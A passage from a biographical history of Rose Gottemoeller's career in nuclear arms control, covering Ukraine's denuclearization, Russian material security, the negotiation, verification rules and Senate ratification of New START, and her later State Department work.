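# Rose Gottemoeller's career in nuclear arms control and diplomacy

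## Studying Soviet forces and securing nuclear weapons, 1977–2008

Rose Gottemoeller (born 1953) is an American arms control official and scholar. She led the US side in negotiating New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, and from 2016 to 2019 she was Deputy Secretary General of NATO, the first woman to hold that post. Most of her working life has gone into the nuclear weapons of the Soviet Union and then of Russia. Her main posts:

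- 1977: Russian linguist at the US ground station of the Washington–Moscow hotline
- 1978 to early 1990s: researcher at the RAND Corporation, with a year's fellowship in government
- 1993–1994: director for Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus on the National Security Council staff
- 1994–1997: deputy director of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, London
- 1997–2000: nonproliferation posts at the Department of Energy
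- 2000–2008: Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, from January 2006 as director of its Moscow Center
- 2009–2014: assistant secretary of state, and chief US negotiator of New START
- 2012–2016: under secretary of state for arms control and international security (acting until March 2014)
- 2016–2019: Deputy Secretary General of NATO
- Since 2019: lecturer and research fellow at Stanford University

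For the early years the chief witness is Gottemoeller herself, in interviews she gave decades later.

### From Russian lessons to arms control

Gottemoeller calls herself a "Sputnik baby". In Stanford University's *Rose Gottemoeller*, an interview about her career, she recalls her father pointing out the first Soviet satellite in the sky over Columbus, Ohio. The launch alarmed the federal government, which then funded Russian teaching in high schools, including hers. She majored in Russian at Georgetown University, planning to become a United Nations interpreter. In Christians for Impact's *Rose Gottemoeller*, a podcast interview, she says that plan lasted about three months. She realized she would never match native speakers, and she came to find the policy-making on the conference floor more interesting than interpreting.

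In 1977 Gottemoeller's Russian got her a job at Fort Detrick in Maryland, at one end of the hotline that Washington and Moscow had set up after the Cuban missile crisis for their leaders to use in an emergency. The hotline first ran partly by ground cable through Finland, where farmers kept cutting it, so the two governments moved it to satellites. Every six hours, when the link switched from one satellite to the next, she checked that the Soviet team near Moscow was still there. In RUSI's *‘Endlessly Fascinating’*, a 2023 conversation at the London defence institute, she says it was "the most boring job I'd ever had at that point".

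RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, hired Gottemoeller in 1978 as assistant to Thomas Wolfe, its senior analyst of the Soviet armed forces. Wolfe was writing *The SALT Experience*, a book on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. In 1972 the talks had produced the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range weapons carried by intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Gottemoeller had no degree in nuclear policy. She learned the subject by reading Soviet military journals and newspapers for Wolfe at the Library of Congress.

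The talks of the 1970s limited delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that carry warheads to their targets, because of how compliance was verified. Each country relied on its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. A satellite could locate a missile silo but could not show how many warheads were under the missile's nose cone, and engineers had learned to put several on one missile. Gottemoeller told the Hoover Institution (2026), in a podcast, that American analysts feared the largest Soviet missile might carry as many as 15. The number of warheads could therefore rise even under a cap on missiles. By her account, this is why negotiators moved from limiting forces to reducing them, and why later treaties also count deployed warheads, which are mounted on missiles or assigned to bombers in service rather than kept in storage.

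After Wolfe retired, Gottemoeller stayed at RAND and published her own work. *Land-attack cruise missiles* (Gottemoeller, 1987) examined a weapon that was causing difficulty in treaty negotiations. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, where she first went in 1985, published the paper. A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft, and ships can carry it with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In the *Steve Fetter Oral History* from Columbia University's AC4, the physicist Steve Fetter recalls that the Soviet side raised the question of limiting sea-launched cruise missiles. The United States refused, arguing that a limit could not be verified because nobody could count the weapons aboard a ship.

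Gottemoeller's main RAND study, *Conflict and Consensus in the Soviet Armed Forces* (1989), traced disputes over modernisation within the Soviet military from 1978 to 1988. The General Staff, the central planning body, pushed through repeated reorganisations. The ground forces, the navy and the strategic rocket forces, which ran the land-based nuclear missiles, tried to cope with the changes and avoided them where they could. Money was tight, Western electronics were improving, and nuclear parity with the United States raised awkward questions about the purpose of more missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms then added to these pressures. The study described a military made up of services with rival interests, which was useful knowledge for someone who might later negotiate with Soviet officers.

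By then she had been at RAND for about a decade and wanted a change. A fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, places researchers in government for a year, and she spent hers on the Soviet desk while the Soviet Union was collapsing. The State Department sent her to Geneva as what she calls a very junior representative at the talks on START I, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet strategic weapons. She was there to learn and claims no influence on the text. The treaty soon came back into her work because the Soviet Union dissolved within a few months of signing it.

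### Working for Clinton

Gottemoeller reached the White House with the help of a friend and fellow nuclear analyst, Janne Nolan. After the 1992 election, Bill Clinton's people offered Nolan a job running the transition team for the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Nolan had a new baby and could not take the job, so she passed it to Gottemoeller. In 1993 Gottemoeller joined the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy.

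Gottemoeller took the notes on Clinton's first telephone call to Russian President Boris Yeltsin, which she remembers as Clinton's first to any foreign leader. Official interpreters were on the line, but because she understood Russian, she could also note when Yeltsin used an odd turn of phrase or sounded agitated. At the first summit between the two presidents, in Vancouver in April 1993, she rode in the presidential limousine as informal translator. When Clinton admired the Russian flags along the route, Yeltsin agreed that they were splendid but pointed out that the city had hung them upside down.

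She says the two presidents liked each other, and her stories support this, though she tells them to make a case. Her 2026 book *Security Through Cooperation* argues against the Kremlin's claim that Clinton set out from the start to threaten Russia. She worked on technology issues, chiefly space cooperation and nuclear security, which a colleague named the "NERD agenda". She says nobody else much wanted these issues, which included the most dangerous problem left by the Soviet collapse.

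### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

Besides Russia, three of the new states had strategic warheads on their soil. In her October 2022 article *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons*, Gottemoeller gives the numbers as 1,900 in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus. These figures exclude shorter-range weapons, known as non-strategic or tactical. Ukraine's share alone was the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal.

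Her task was to get all three countries to give up the weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states. That would leave Russia as the Soviet Union's only nuclear successor, which Moscow also wanted. Ukraine was the most difficult of the three. Her *New York Times* article *A Deal That Worked* (Gottemoeller, 2003) describes a parliament full of deputies determined to keep the missiles as protection against Russia. Colonel General Volodymyr Tolubko, a former commander in the Soviet rocket forces, argued publicly that Ukraine could run its own nuclear force. In mid-1993, many of the missile units on Ukrainian territory, including some with custody of the warheads, took an oath to Ukraine.

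Ukraine had the warheads but could not fire them, because Moscow still controlled the missiles. The Americans told Kyiv that it would have to cut the command links to Moscow and build new ones. Gottemoeller thinks an attempt would have led to an early war with Russia, perhaps a nuclear one. Ukraine also had no uranium enrichment plant. But it had the scientists and industry to supply most of what was missing fairly quickly, so Washington could not just wait for Kyiv to give up the idea of its own nuclear arsenal.

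Russia and Ukraine first tried to settle the matter themselves. When those talks seemed to break down in September 1993, the United States joined in, and on 14 January 1994 Clinton, Yeltsin and the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. *The Trilateral Process*, a history by the former US diplomat Steven Pifer, describes the terms. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for elimination in return for security assurances, payment for the highly enriched uranium inside them, and American help in dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers.

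Weapons uranium can be diluted into fuel for power stations, so under the uranium clause Russia could pay Ukraine with fuel rods for use in Ukraine's existing reactors. The Nunn–Lugar programme, which two senators had created in 1991 to help former Soviet states secure and scrap their weapons, paid for the dismantling, and the work followed START I procedures. Ukraine worried that Russia might reuse the warheads on its own missiles. Moscow and Kyiv resolved this without American help by having Ukrainian inspectors watch the dismantling inside the Russian warhead plants. Gottemoeller knows of almost no other case in which a country has let foreign inspectors into such plants. Many of the inspectors had served in the Soviet nuclear forces, so there was little new for them to learn.

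Gottemoeller has called herself "an architect of the Ukraine accord", and there is some evidence for this besides her word. When she left the White House in December 1994, Clinton wrote to thank her for "your tireless work in conceiving and helping to negotiate the Trilateral Statement". She published the letter herself, and farewell letters tend to be generous, but "conceiving" is a strong word for a president to use of a staff member. In the Belfer Center's *Ukraine Illuminated*, a report on a later gathering of the people involved, another negotiator recalls that Gottemoeller waylaid Clinton on his way to his mother's funeral because a crucial step needed his consent. She gives much of the credit for the deal to the president and vice president, who stepped in whenever someone had to "muscle or cajole" the parties.

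Russia, the United States and Britain gave the assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994. In a separate memorandum for each country, their leaders promised to respect its independence and existing borders and to refrain from the threat or use of force against it. The memorandums repeated obligations already in the United Nations Charter and created no new legal duty to defend anyone. At the same gathering, Yeltsin lost his temper in public over NATO's plans to expand and spoke of a "cold peace".

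### Did Ukraine give up too much?

Russia broke the promise in 2014, when it seized Crimea and went to war in the Donbas, and again with its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Days before that invasion, Volodymyr Zelensky criticized the memorandum at the Munich Security Conference. It is hard to answer the objection that Ukraine traded its weapons for security and, as Persuasion's *When the West Defanged Ukraine* puts it, "wound up with neither". The Ukrainian community newspaper Homin reports that Clinton has repeatedly said he regrets pressing Ukraine to disarm.

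Gottemoeller has not changed her mind, though she writes that rereading Clinton's letter made her examine her conscience. She argues partly from what anyone could have known, since Russia accepted Ukraine's borders, including Crimea, in 1994 and again in binding treaties in 1997. She also argues that if Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have been a poor, isolated new country with its space and aircraft industries shut out of world markets. Disarming, in her view, gave it three decades to become a nation with the will to fight.

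The argument about feasibility seems strong. A half-built deterrent would have been most dangerous to Ukraine when Ukraine was weakest, because the country it was meant to deter held the launch codes. The argument about isolation is weaker than it looks, because the isolation was partly a threat by the United States about what it and its allies would do to Ukraine. Nobody can test the claim about the thirty years.

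*The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive, shows that Ukraine's negotiators bargained hard in their own interest over nuclear weapons that were already deteriorating. But the deal set no consequences for a country that broke it. In 2003 Gottemoeller had called the security assurances "critical" in persuading Ukraine to sign, which makes their failure in 2014 harder to treat as a side issue. *Ignoring Ukraine's Security*, published by Just Security, explains that this failure is also why Ukrainians now resist any peace with Russia that rests on a similar document.

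### Uranium behind a broken fence

Gottemoeller left Washington within days of the Budapest signing and spent three years in London as deputy director of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. She returned in November 1997 to head the Energy Department's Office of Nonproliferation and National Security, then became assistant secretary and later deputy under secretary. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Rose Gottemoeller*, she was responsible for all the department's nonproliferation cooperation with Russia and the other newly independent states.

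The loose uranium and plutonium in Russian laboratories was often much less well protected than Ukraine's warheads, which had been under military guard. In the early 1990s Fetter, who then worked at the Pentagon, visited the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow. Weeds grew along the fence, and staff waved him and the other distinguished visitors around the radiation detector at the door. Inside he saw small discs of highly enriched uranium, with no identifying marks that he could recall, and he had the impression he could have walked out with a handful in his pocket.

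The department's remedy was called material protection, control and accounting, and Fetter had seen a failure of each on his visit. Protection means fences and guards, control means detectors that everyone passes through, and accounting means knowing how much material there is and where it is. The programme began before Gottemoeller's time. Jeffrey Hughes, Fetter's interviewer and a former Energy Department official, told Columbia University's AC4 that in early 1994 Charles Curtis, then the department's under secretary, found $2 million and took it to Kurchatov. The institute invited the Russian atomic ministry's other laboratories and factories to visit, and American weapons laboratories showed them the equipment. Hughes thinks this persuaded them. Other sites asked for the same, and the yearly budget rose to $15 million, then $100 million, then $200 million.

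The programme Gottemoeller took over in 1997 was growing, with work under way at many sites. Its budget shows how seriously Washington took the danger, but a better measure of safety is the share of the uranium and plutonium behind working detectors that Russian staff keep switched on after the Americans leave.

Spending the money was also a problem. The US and Russian governments had already argued over a storage site for plutonium from dismantled warheads. The Russian atomic minister, Viktor Mikhailov, offered to build it if the Americans sent $400 million, and gave them a bank account number. US officials could not spend public funds that way, and a long discussion followed.

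Disposal worked well for uranium. Under a deal that ran from 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tons of it, enough for some 20,000 bombs, and sold it to American power stations. Plutonium was harder to dispose of. Fetter argues that reactor fuel made with it costs more than ordinary fuel even if the plutonium is free. Russia would burn its plutonium in reactors only if the United States paid. The United States decided to burn some of its own and bury the rest, and in Fetter's judgment "wasted billions of dollars" on the plant to make the fuel. That failure unfolded over many years and several administrations, so it would be unfair to blame it on Gottemoeller, who left office in 2000.

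### Carnegie and Moscow

From the Energy Department she went to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank with an office in Moscow. She was a senior associate in Washington from October 2000 to December 2005, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rose Gottemoeller Nominated as Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance* (2009). She then directed the Moscow Center from January 2006 to December 2008, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Dmitri Trenin Appointed Director, Carnegie Moscow Center* (2009), in which her successor mentions her three years in charge. She also gives the dates as 2006 to 2008. Carnegie's own profile of her dates the directorship from 2000 to 2005, evidently using the dates of her Washington job by mistake.

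In the Hoover Institution podcast, Gottemoeller says she was working at the Moscow Center on the day in December 2001 when President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. She was in Moscow that day, but her post was in Washington. She had an appointment in the Kremlin with Marshal Igor Sergeyev, a military adviser to President Vladimir Putin, and expected a cold reception. Sergeyev told her that Russia would take steps to defend itself and would not overreact. She concludes that the withdrawal was not yet the great grievance that Moscow later made it, though one conversation with an adviser is weak evidence of what Putin thought.

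Her 2003 article, written at Carnegie, used Ukraine's experience to propose a deal with North Korea. The United States had reached nuclear deals with both countries in 1994, and only the Ukrainian one had held. Gottemoeller attributed this to a clear goal, constant high-level attention, and firm demands with deadlines and penalties, but also to the North Koreans being less trustworthy. She proposed offering North Korea a similar package of security assurances, money for dismantling and help with energy. She acknowledged that Ukraine's uranium had a market value that could cover the cost of fuel rods, whereas nobody wanted to buy North Korea's plutonium. She did not discuss a larger difference, Ukraine's wish to join Europe, which gave the threat of isolation some force in Kyiv. It is hard to see what would have given that threat similar force in Pyongyang.

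As director in Moscow, she also co-chaired the center's nonproliferation programme, started a forum on energy security and ran seminars on Iran's nuclear programme with Russian officials and experts. A series of round tables in 2008 mattered most for her own future. START I was due to expire in December 2009 and had no agreed replacement. Gottemoeller brought American experts to Moscow to discuss the next treaty with Russian ones. She did not know who would win that year's presidential election, so she invited both Republicans and Democrats and asked what they wanted.

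Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 talks. Experts and former officials from different countries meet unofficially, without the power to commit their governments to anything, and report to them afterwards. It is difficult to show that such talks change policy, but they gave Gottemoeller an early look at the options for a new treaty, and many of the people who would argue over it got to know her. She believes this helped her get her next job. In March 2009 President Barack Obama nominated her as assistant secretary of state, with the task of negotiating the successor to START I.

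## Negotiating New START and winning Senate approval, 2009–2011

In December 2008, during her last weeks in Moscow, Gottemoeller missed a call from the office of Hillary Clinton, Obama's choice for secretary of state, which wanted to interview her. She could not play the voicemail in Russia and returned the call when she landed in Washington. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Policy Impact Spotlight*, a Stanford profile, she recalls an exhausting hour and a half in a borrowed New York apartment, after which she was sure she had done badly. Clinton offered her the post of assistant secretary the next day and proposed her to the White House as chief negotiator. She was the first woman to lead a major nuclear arms negotiation, according to CISAC's *Negotiating the New START Treaty*, a Stanford page about her 2021 memoir of that name.

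Most of the inside account of the talks comes from Gottemoeller's memoir and the interviews she gave about it. Reviewers praised the book. Oliker (2022), in *Negotiators, Take Heed*, called it a "master class" in reaching a deal, though not a book for readers who want soul-searching about American policy. Linton Brooks, who was the last chief US negotiator of START I and so well placed to spot mistakes, found a single factual error in the memoir (*How to Succeed at Arms Control Despite Tough Odds*, 2021). Both reviewers disclose that they know her, Brooks as a friend of almost four decades, and neither compares her account with a Russian one.

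### Eight months

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, met in London on 1 April 2009 and instructed their negotiators to work on a new treaty reducing strategic offensive weapons. The two governments would discuss missile defence separately. A few days later, in Prague, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons.

START I would expire on 5 December, which left eight months to negotiate a replacement. Once it lapsed, neither country would be able to send inspectors to the other's missile bases. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had set a lower limit on deployed warheads, at most 2,200 for each country, but it had no verification system of its own and relied on START I's.

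According to Brooks, START I took nine years and six chief negotiators. In a 2021 talk at Chatham House, Gottemoeller said she used to hear the theme from *Mission: Impossible* in her head. In May 2009, however, she told Interfax (2009) that she was optimistic "with a measure of common sense". She now thinks the deadline helped because Medvedev had also accepted it, so his diplomats could not prolong the talks.

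### Across the table from Antonov

Her counterpart was Anatoly Antonov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's disarmament department. They could start work quickly because she had already invited him to speak at Carnegie's Moscow Center and had eaten lunch with him there. They talked in a mix of Russian and English.

A Russian military newspaper complained that the Americans had sent a tough woman whom the Russian side would never get the better of. Gottemoeller believes the real target was Antonov, who now had to prove how tough he was. He began shutting her out of meetings in the Kremlin. The men on her own delegation thought she was too calm and wanted the Russians to see her angry. The next time the Russians brought up missile defence, she shouted at them. Her colleagues were jubilant, and she concluded that a little "street theatre" can help reassure one's own side.

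Missile defence was the largest dispute. A country that can shoot down some incoming missiles weakens its rival's deterrent, and the effect grows as the number of missiles falls. Russia therefore wanted the new treaty to restrain American defences. The United States wanted to leave them out, as the London instructions did. In July 2009 the presidents met again, this time in Moscow, and reached a partial compromise, agreeing that the treaty would mention the connection between offensive and defensive weapons.

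The preamble of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* acknowledges a link between offensive and defensive arms, and adds that current defences do not undermine either country's offensive forces. The treaty also has one binding rule on missile defence, which bans converting more missile silos to hold defensive interceptors. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains its origin. The United States had already converted five silos in California. Russia feared that the Americans could quickly reverse such conversions and add offensive missiles with little warning, so it first asked them to undo the five conversions or count the silos. Washington refused, but offered to convert no more if Russia left those five out of the count. At the signing, each government issued a non-binding statement. Russia reserved the right to withdraw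 if American defences came to threaten its nuclear forces, and the United States announced that it would go on improving them.

Sharing missile test data was a smaller but more political issue. During a test flight a missile transmits measurements, called telemetry, which START I required both countries to leave unencrypted. That treaty assigned every missile of a type a fixed number of warheads, usually the most that the type had carried in tests, rather than counting the warheads on each missile. Test data therefore helped to verify the treaty's limits. Senior members of Congress wanted the sharing to continue. Russia was testing new missiles while the United States mostly flew old ones, so Russia would reveal more. New START counts actual warheads and does not need the data, as Gottemoeller explained to Senator Richard Lugar, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.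 The negotiators still agreed to exchange data on up to five launches a year, on equal terms, in what looks like a concession to Congress. In practice, the two countries exchanged data only once a year.

The United States wanted inspections that would help it keep track of Russia's mobile missiles, which travel on large trucks and are hard to find by satellite. Under START I, American monitors had watched the gates of the Votkinsk factory where Russia assembled the missiles. Russia wanted the monitors out, and both governments wanted a cheaper system. The Americans gave up the permanent post, and in return Russia would give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, and every missile and bomber under the treaty would carry its own identifying number. START I had required such numbers only for mobile missiles.

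CSIS's *The Negotiator Files*, an interview with Gottemoeller, identifies new types of weapon and missile defence as main sources of tension. The United States wanted the option of putting conventional warheads on long-range missiles. Antonov, by then deputy defence minister, told the Russian journal Security Index that such weapons had been one of the burning issues in the talks. The treaty permits them but counts them under the nuclear limits, so a country at its ceiling would have to give up a nuclear warhead for each conventional one. The negotiators also created a joint commission where either country could raise questions about weapons that did not yet exist. It could settle those questions only if both countries agreed, which left the hardest cases for later.

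### The speech that disappeared

In November 2009 both delegations were making concessions quickly when the Russians withdrew several important ones. Gottemoeller threw her second and last tantrum. She has heard secondhand that Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, walked into a meeting of Russia's national security council and crossed out one item after another on the decision sheet. START I expired on 5 December with nothing to replace it.

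Around then, by Gottemoeller's account, Putin told a youth group in Vladivostok that the treaty was a waste of time because it did not limit missile defence. Heartbroken, she asked her research assistant to follow the story as Moscow woke up, then went to bed. In the morning she found an email from the assistant, who had looked for the reports at two Russian news agencies and found only a notice that the story had been taken down.

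Gottemoeller concludes that Medvedev overruled Putin. She told the story in the Carnegie Council's *Negotiating the New START Treaty, with Rose Gottemoeller* (2021) and again at RUSI, as evidence against the common view that Medvedev never stood up to Putin. But she infers this from missing news stories. Agencies withdraw reports for other reasons, including errors, and Putin's own staff might have wanted this one softened. The talks continued, which fits her conclusion but would fit equally well if Putin was bargaining and never meant to end them.

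The military helped restart the talks. Gottemoeller had already asked Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to meet his Russian counterpart, General Nikolai Makarov, in Geneva. She wanted a senior officer rather than a more senior diplomat because the numerical limits were mainly a military question. Brooks thinks this was an excellent decision. In January 2010 the two men met again in Moscow, where Mullen helped persuade the Russians to accept the identifying numbers. Over lunch, Russian generals quizzed Gottemoeller in Russian on how much she knew about nuclear weapons.

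### Trouble with Washington

Gottemoeller says the Russians were not her most difficult problem. Her memoir describes reprimands from Washington by video call, and she thought she might lose her post. Some senior officials told her she would never succeed. Others seemed to believe that a delegation could finish a negotiation by sending over a draft and collecting comments. Near the end, the White House sent two senior State Department officials to Geneva to "assist", which her team took as a lack of confidence. She reassured them that an even larger group had come for the last days of START I, but Brooks found that this was an error and that no one had come.

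Brooks also points out that the White House never gave Gottemoeller the rank of ambassador, which she leaves out of her book. Diplomats read that rank as a sign of whether a negotiator can speak for a government. Clinton did defend her. Gottemoeller puts part of the blame on herself, saying that she had not worked on Obama's campaign, hardly knew the people around him, and should have phoned them instead of relying on official channels. White House staff might tell it differently, since the president wanted a treaty by December and the delegation missed that date.

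Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, but the technical annexes still needed a final line-by-line check in both languages. At some point the exhausted Russian team in Geneva said it was going home to rest and left for the airport. Gottemoeller reported this to her superior, Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher, who told her, "I keep defending you from the White House and you keep screwing up." Within the hour, ash from an Icelandic volcano had closed Geneva airport. The Russians turned back, took the weekend off and finished the work soon after.

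### What the treaty counts

Each country had seven years to bring its forces under these ceilings:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed delivery vehicles
- 800 launchers, meaning missile silos, submarine tubes, mobile launchers and heavy bombers, whether or not they are in service

The last limit stopped a country from keeping hundreds of empty silos and tubes ready for stored missiles. Within the ceilings, each country could choose its own mix of forces. START I had set separate limits on the Soviet missiles that most worried Washington, but by 2010 the United States cared more about its own flexibility.

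On missiles, every warhead counts. A bomber counts as one warhead however many it can carry. An invented force shows what follows from this:

| Force | Delivery vehicles | Warheads as counted | Warheads with bombers full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 submarine missiles with five warheads each | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 bombers with room for 16 weapons each | 60 | 60 | 960 |
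| Total | 660 | 1,460 | 2,360 |

This country is within the treaty's limits and could keep another 140 launchers empty or out of service. It could also deliver 900 more warheads than the treaty counts. The negotiators accepted this undercount because neither the United States nor Russia normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. Inspectors would find none to count, so the negotiators settled on an arbitrary number per bomber.

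The counting rules also make it hard to say how large a cut the treaty made. Stanford's profile of Gottemoeller describes the fall from about 6,000 deployed warheads to 1,550 as a 30 percent reduction, but it is about 74 percent. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) makes clear that the 30 percent figure is measured from the Moscow Treaty's ceiling of 2,200. That figure is the fairer measure of what New START itself required, since earlier treaties had already lowered the ceiling to that level.

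### How each country checked the other

Each country still did much of its monitoring with satellites and other national technical means. To help with this, each gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and identifying numbers, and updated the figures every six months. Between updates, each notified the other when, for instance, a missile moved from a base to a repair plant. Inspectors then checked whether the database was accurate.

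Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers in service. On arrival, the inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried. They then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Up to eight were Type Two inspections, at storage sites, repair plants and test ranges. There, inspectors checked missiles and launchers that were not deployed and confirmed that the other country had scrapped or converted the ones it claimed to have removed.

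Even a sample of ten missiles a year can reveal large-scale cheating. If a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors who chose ten missiles at random would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year. If it put them on one missile in a hundred, the chance would drop to about 10 percent, but the country would also gain much less.

### Sixty-seven votes

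A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. The Democrats and their allies had 58 seats, so the administration needed at least nine Republicans. Gottemoeller says it is a toss-up whether the Russians or the Senate were harder to negotiate with.

The rule on bombers was easy to criticise. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, an analysis on former official Christopher Ford's website, argued that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The treaty's defenders replied that the bombers' weapons were in storage anyway, and that START I had also counted many bombers as a single warhead. These points explain the rule, but Ford's arithmetic is still correct. A better defence is that bombers take hours to reach their targets, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

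Republicans also objected that New START ignored non-strategic weapons, of which Russia had many more. In remarks that the Carnegie Endowment (2010) summarised that June, Gottemoeller responded that the administration hoped to address these weapons, and warheads in storage, in its next talks with Russia. The Senate's resolution of approval required the administration to seek such talks within a year of the treaty's entry into force, though Russia would have to agree to them.

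Senators also returned to missile defence, where the administration had much the stronger argument. John McCain proposed striking the preamble's sentence on offensive and defensive weapons, which some senators feared would constrain the United States. Supporters replied that the sentence imposed no obligation and that changing the text would require Russia's consent, which would kill the treaty. The ban on converting silos did bind the United States, but Obama's national security adviser, James Jones, called it a "limit in theory, but not in reality". The Pentagon had no plans to convert any more silos, and building new ones was quicker and cheaper.

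Critics of the verification system could point out that New START allowed only 18 short-notice inspections, compared with 28 under START I, and that there were no longer monitors at Votkinsk. Ford also saw a loophole for missiles carried on trains, because the treaty defines a mobile launcher as self-propelled, which a railway wagon is not. Supporters answered that a Type One inspection covered as much as two START I inspections, and that the treaty's general definition of a launcher included trains. Some critics also argued that Russia would probably cut its forces without any treaty. Even if that was true, American inspectors had had no access since December 2009, and rejecting New START would not have restored it.

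Gottemoeller helped to organise letters to individual senators and statements of support from religious denominations. She also worked to keep conditions that Russia would have to meet out of the resolution, since a quarrel over conditions had sunk an earlier treaty, START II. At Mullen's suggestion, the White House asked Colin Powell, a retired general and Republican former secretary of state, for his support. After Powell had seen Vice President Joe Biden and others, he questioned Gottemoeller alone for half an hour about every detail of the limits and inspections, giving no hint of what he thought. He later telephoned Mullen to say he would back the treaty. She and Senator John Kerry also tried to win over McCain, but he was furious about Obama's plan to let gay people serve openly in the military and walked out without discussing the treaty.

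The decisive Republican seemed to be Jon Kyl of Arizona, who wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The administration pledged an extra $10 billion over ten years. On 16 November, after Republican gains in the midterm elections, Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year. Obama decided to press for a vote without him. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* reports that the Senate voted 67–28 to end debate on 21 December and approved the treaty 71–26 the next day, with 13 Republicans in favour. The Senate had approved the earlier Moscow Treaty 95–0. McCain voted against New START, even though the Senate had added his amendment on missile defence to the resolution.

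Russia's parliament approved New START in January 2011, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February. Inspections began in April, sixteen months after those under START I had stopped. The treaty was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. Gottemoeller credits the idea for the extension to herself and her lawyer. President Biden used it in 2021 without needing the Senate's approval again. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

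## Treaty compliance at the State Department and work at NATO, 2012–2019

In February 2012, a year after New START entered into force, Gottemoeller succeeded Ellen Tauscher as under secretary of state for arms control and international security. She was acting under secretary for the first two years and also kept her old job as assistant secretary. The under secretary advises the secretary of state on arms control, non-proliferation and political-military affairs (NATO, 2016).

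The State Department also leads work on an annual report to Congress about whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. Intelligence agencies report on weapons that might break a treaty, and officials from several departments judge whether they do. The government published none of these reports between 2005 and July 2010, when the Obama administration revived them while Gottemoeller was assistant secretary.

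The officials who write these reports separate outright violations from unresolved concerns, but that distinction was hard to maintain in front of Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Russian Arms Control Cheating and the Administration's Responses* (2015), the record of a December 2014 hearing, shows Representative Michael Turner demanding yes-or-no answers from Gottemoeller, treaty by treaty. She eventually named five agreements that Russia was breaking, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. She objected that Moscow had never fully accounted for its Soviet-era chemical weapons programme. But Russia was also destroying its old stocks on schedule and had helped remove 1,300 tons of chemical weapons from Syria.

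### Two years of waiting for the Senate

Obama first nominated Gottemoeller for the permanent post in September 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *Gottemoeller Confirmed by Senate* (2014). He nominated her again in May 2013, but Marco Rubio, a Republican senator from Florida, blocked a vote until that nomination expired at the end of the year. Obama had to resubmit her name in January 2014.

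Rubio said he feared that Obama would cut the American arsenal without a treaty. At her hearing in September 2013, Gottemoeller told him that "unilateral reductions are not on the table", but she did not rule them out for the future. Bergstrom (2014), in *Rubio vs Gottemoeller*, calls this fear unfounded and suspects it was motivated by party politics, since the only presidents who had made such cuts were Republicans, George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush.

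The history is right, but Rubio had some reason to ask. In June 2013 the Pentagon had concluded that the United States could cut its deployed warheads to as much as a third below New START's limit, or about 1,000, and still have enough whether or not Russia did the same. Obama said he would make cuts only together with Russia.

The senators' other complaint was about the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In February 2014 Rubio, John Cornyn and James Risch accused Gottemoeller of being slow to pursue evidence of Russian violations and to tell the Senate about them. The three published their reasons a week before the vote, although Bergstrom writes that her opponents "essentially kept their reasons to themselves".

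The Senate confirmed Gottemoeller by 58 votes to 42 on 6 March 2014, with six Republicans in favor and three Democrats against. She took the oath the next day. Rubio and others also held up Frank Rose, her successor as assistant secretary, partly over the INF Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Confirms Frank Rose* (2015).

### The Russian missile

Washington and Moscow destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty. Both governments had wanted to eliminate the missiles because they could reach their targets with little warning. After the treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, the United States had to rely on satellites and other national technical means to monitor compliance.

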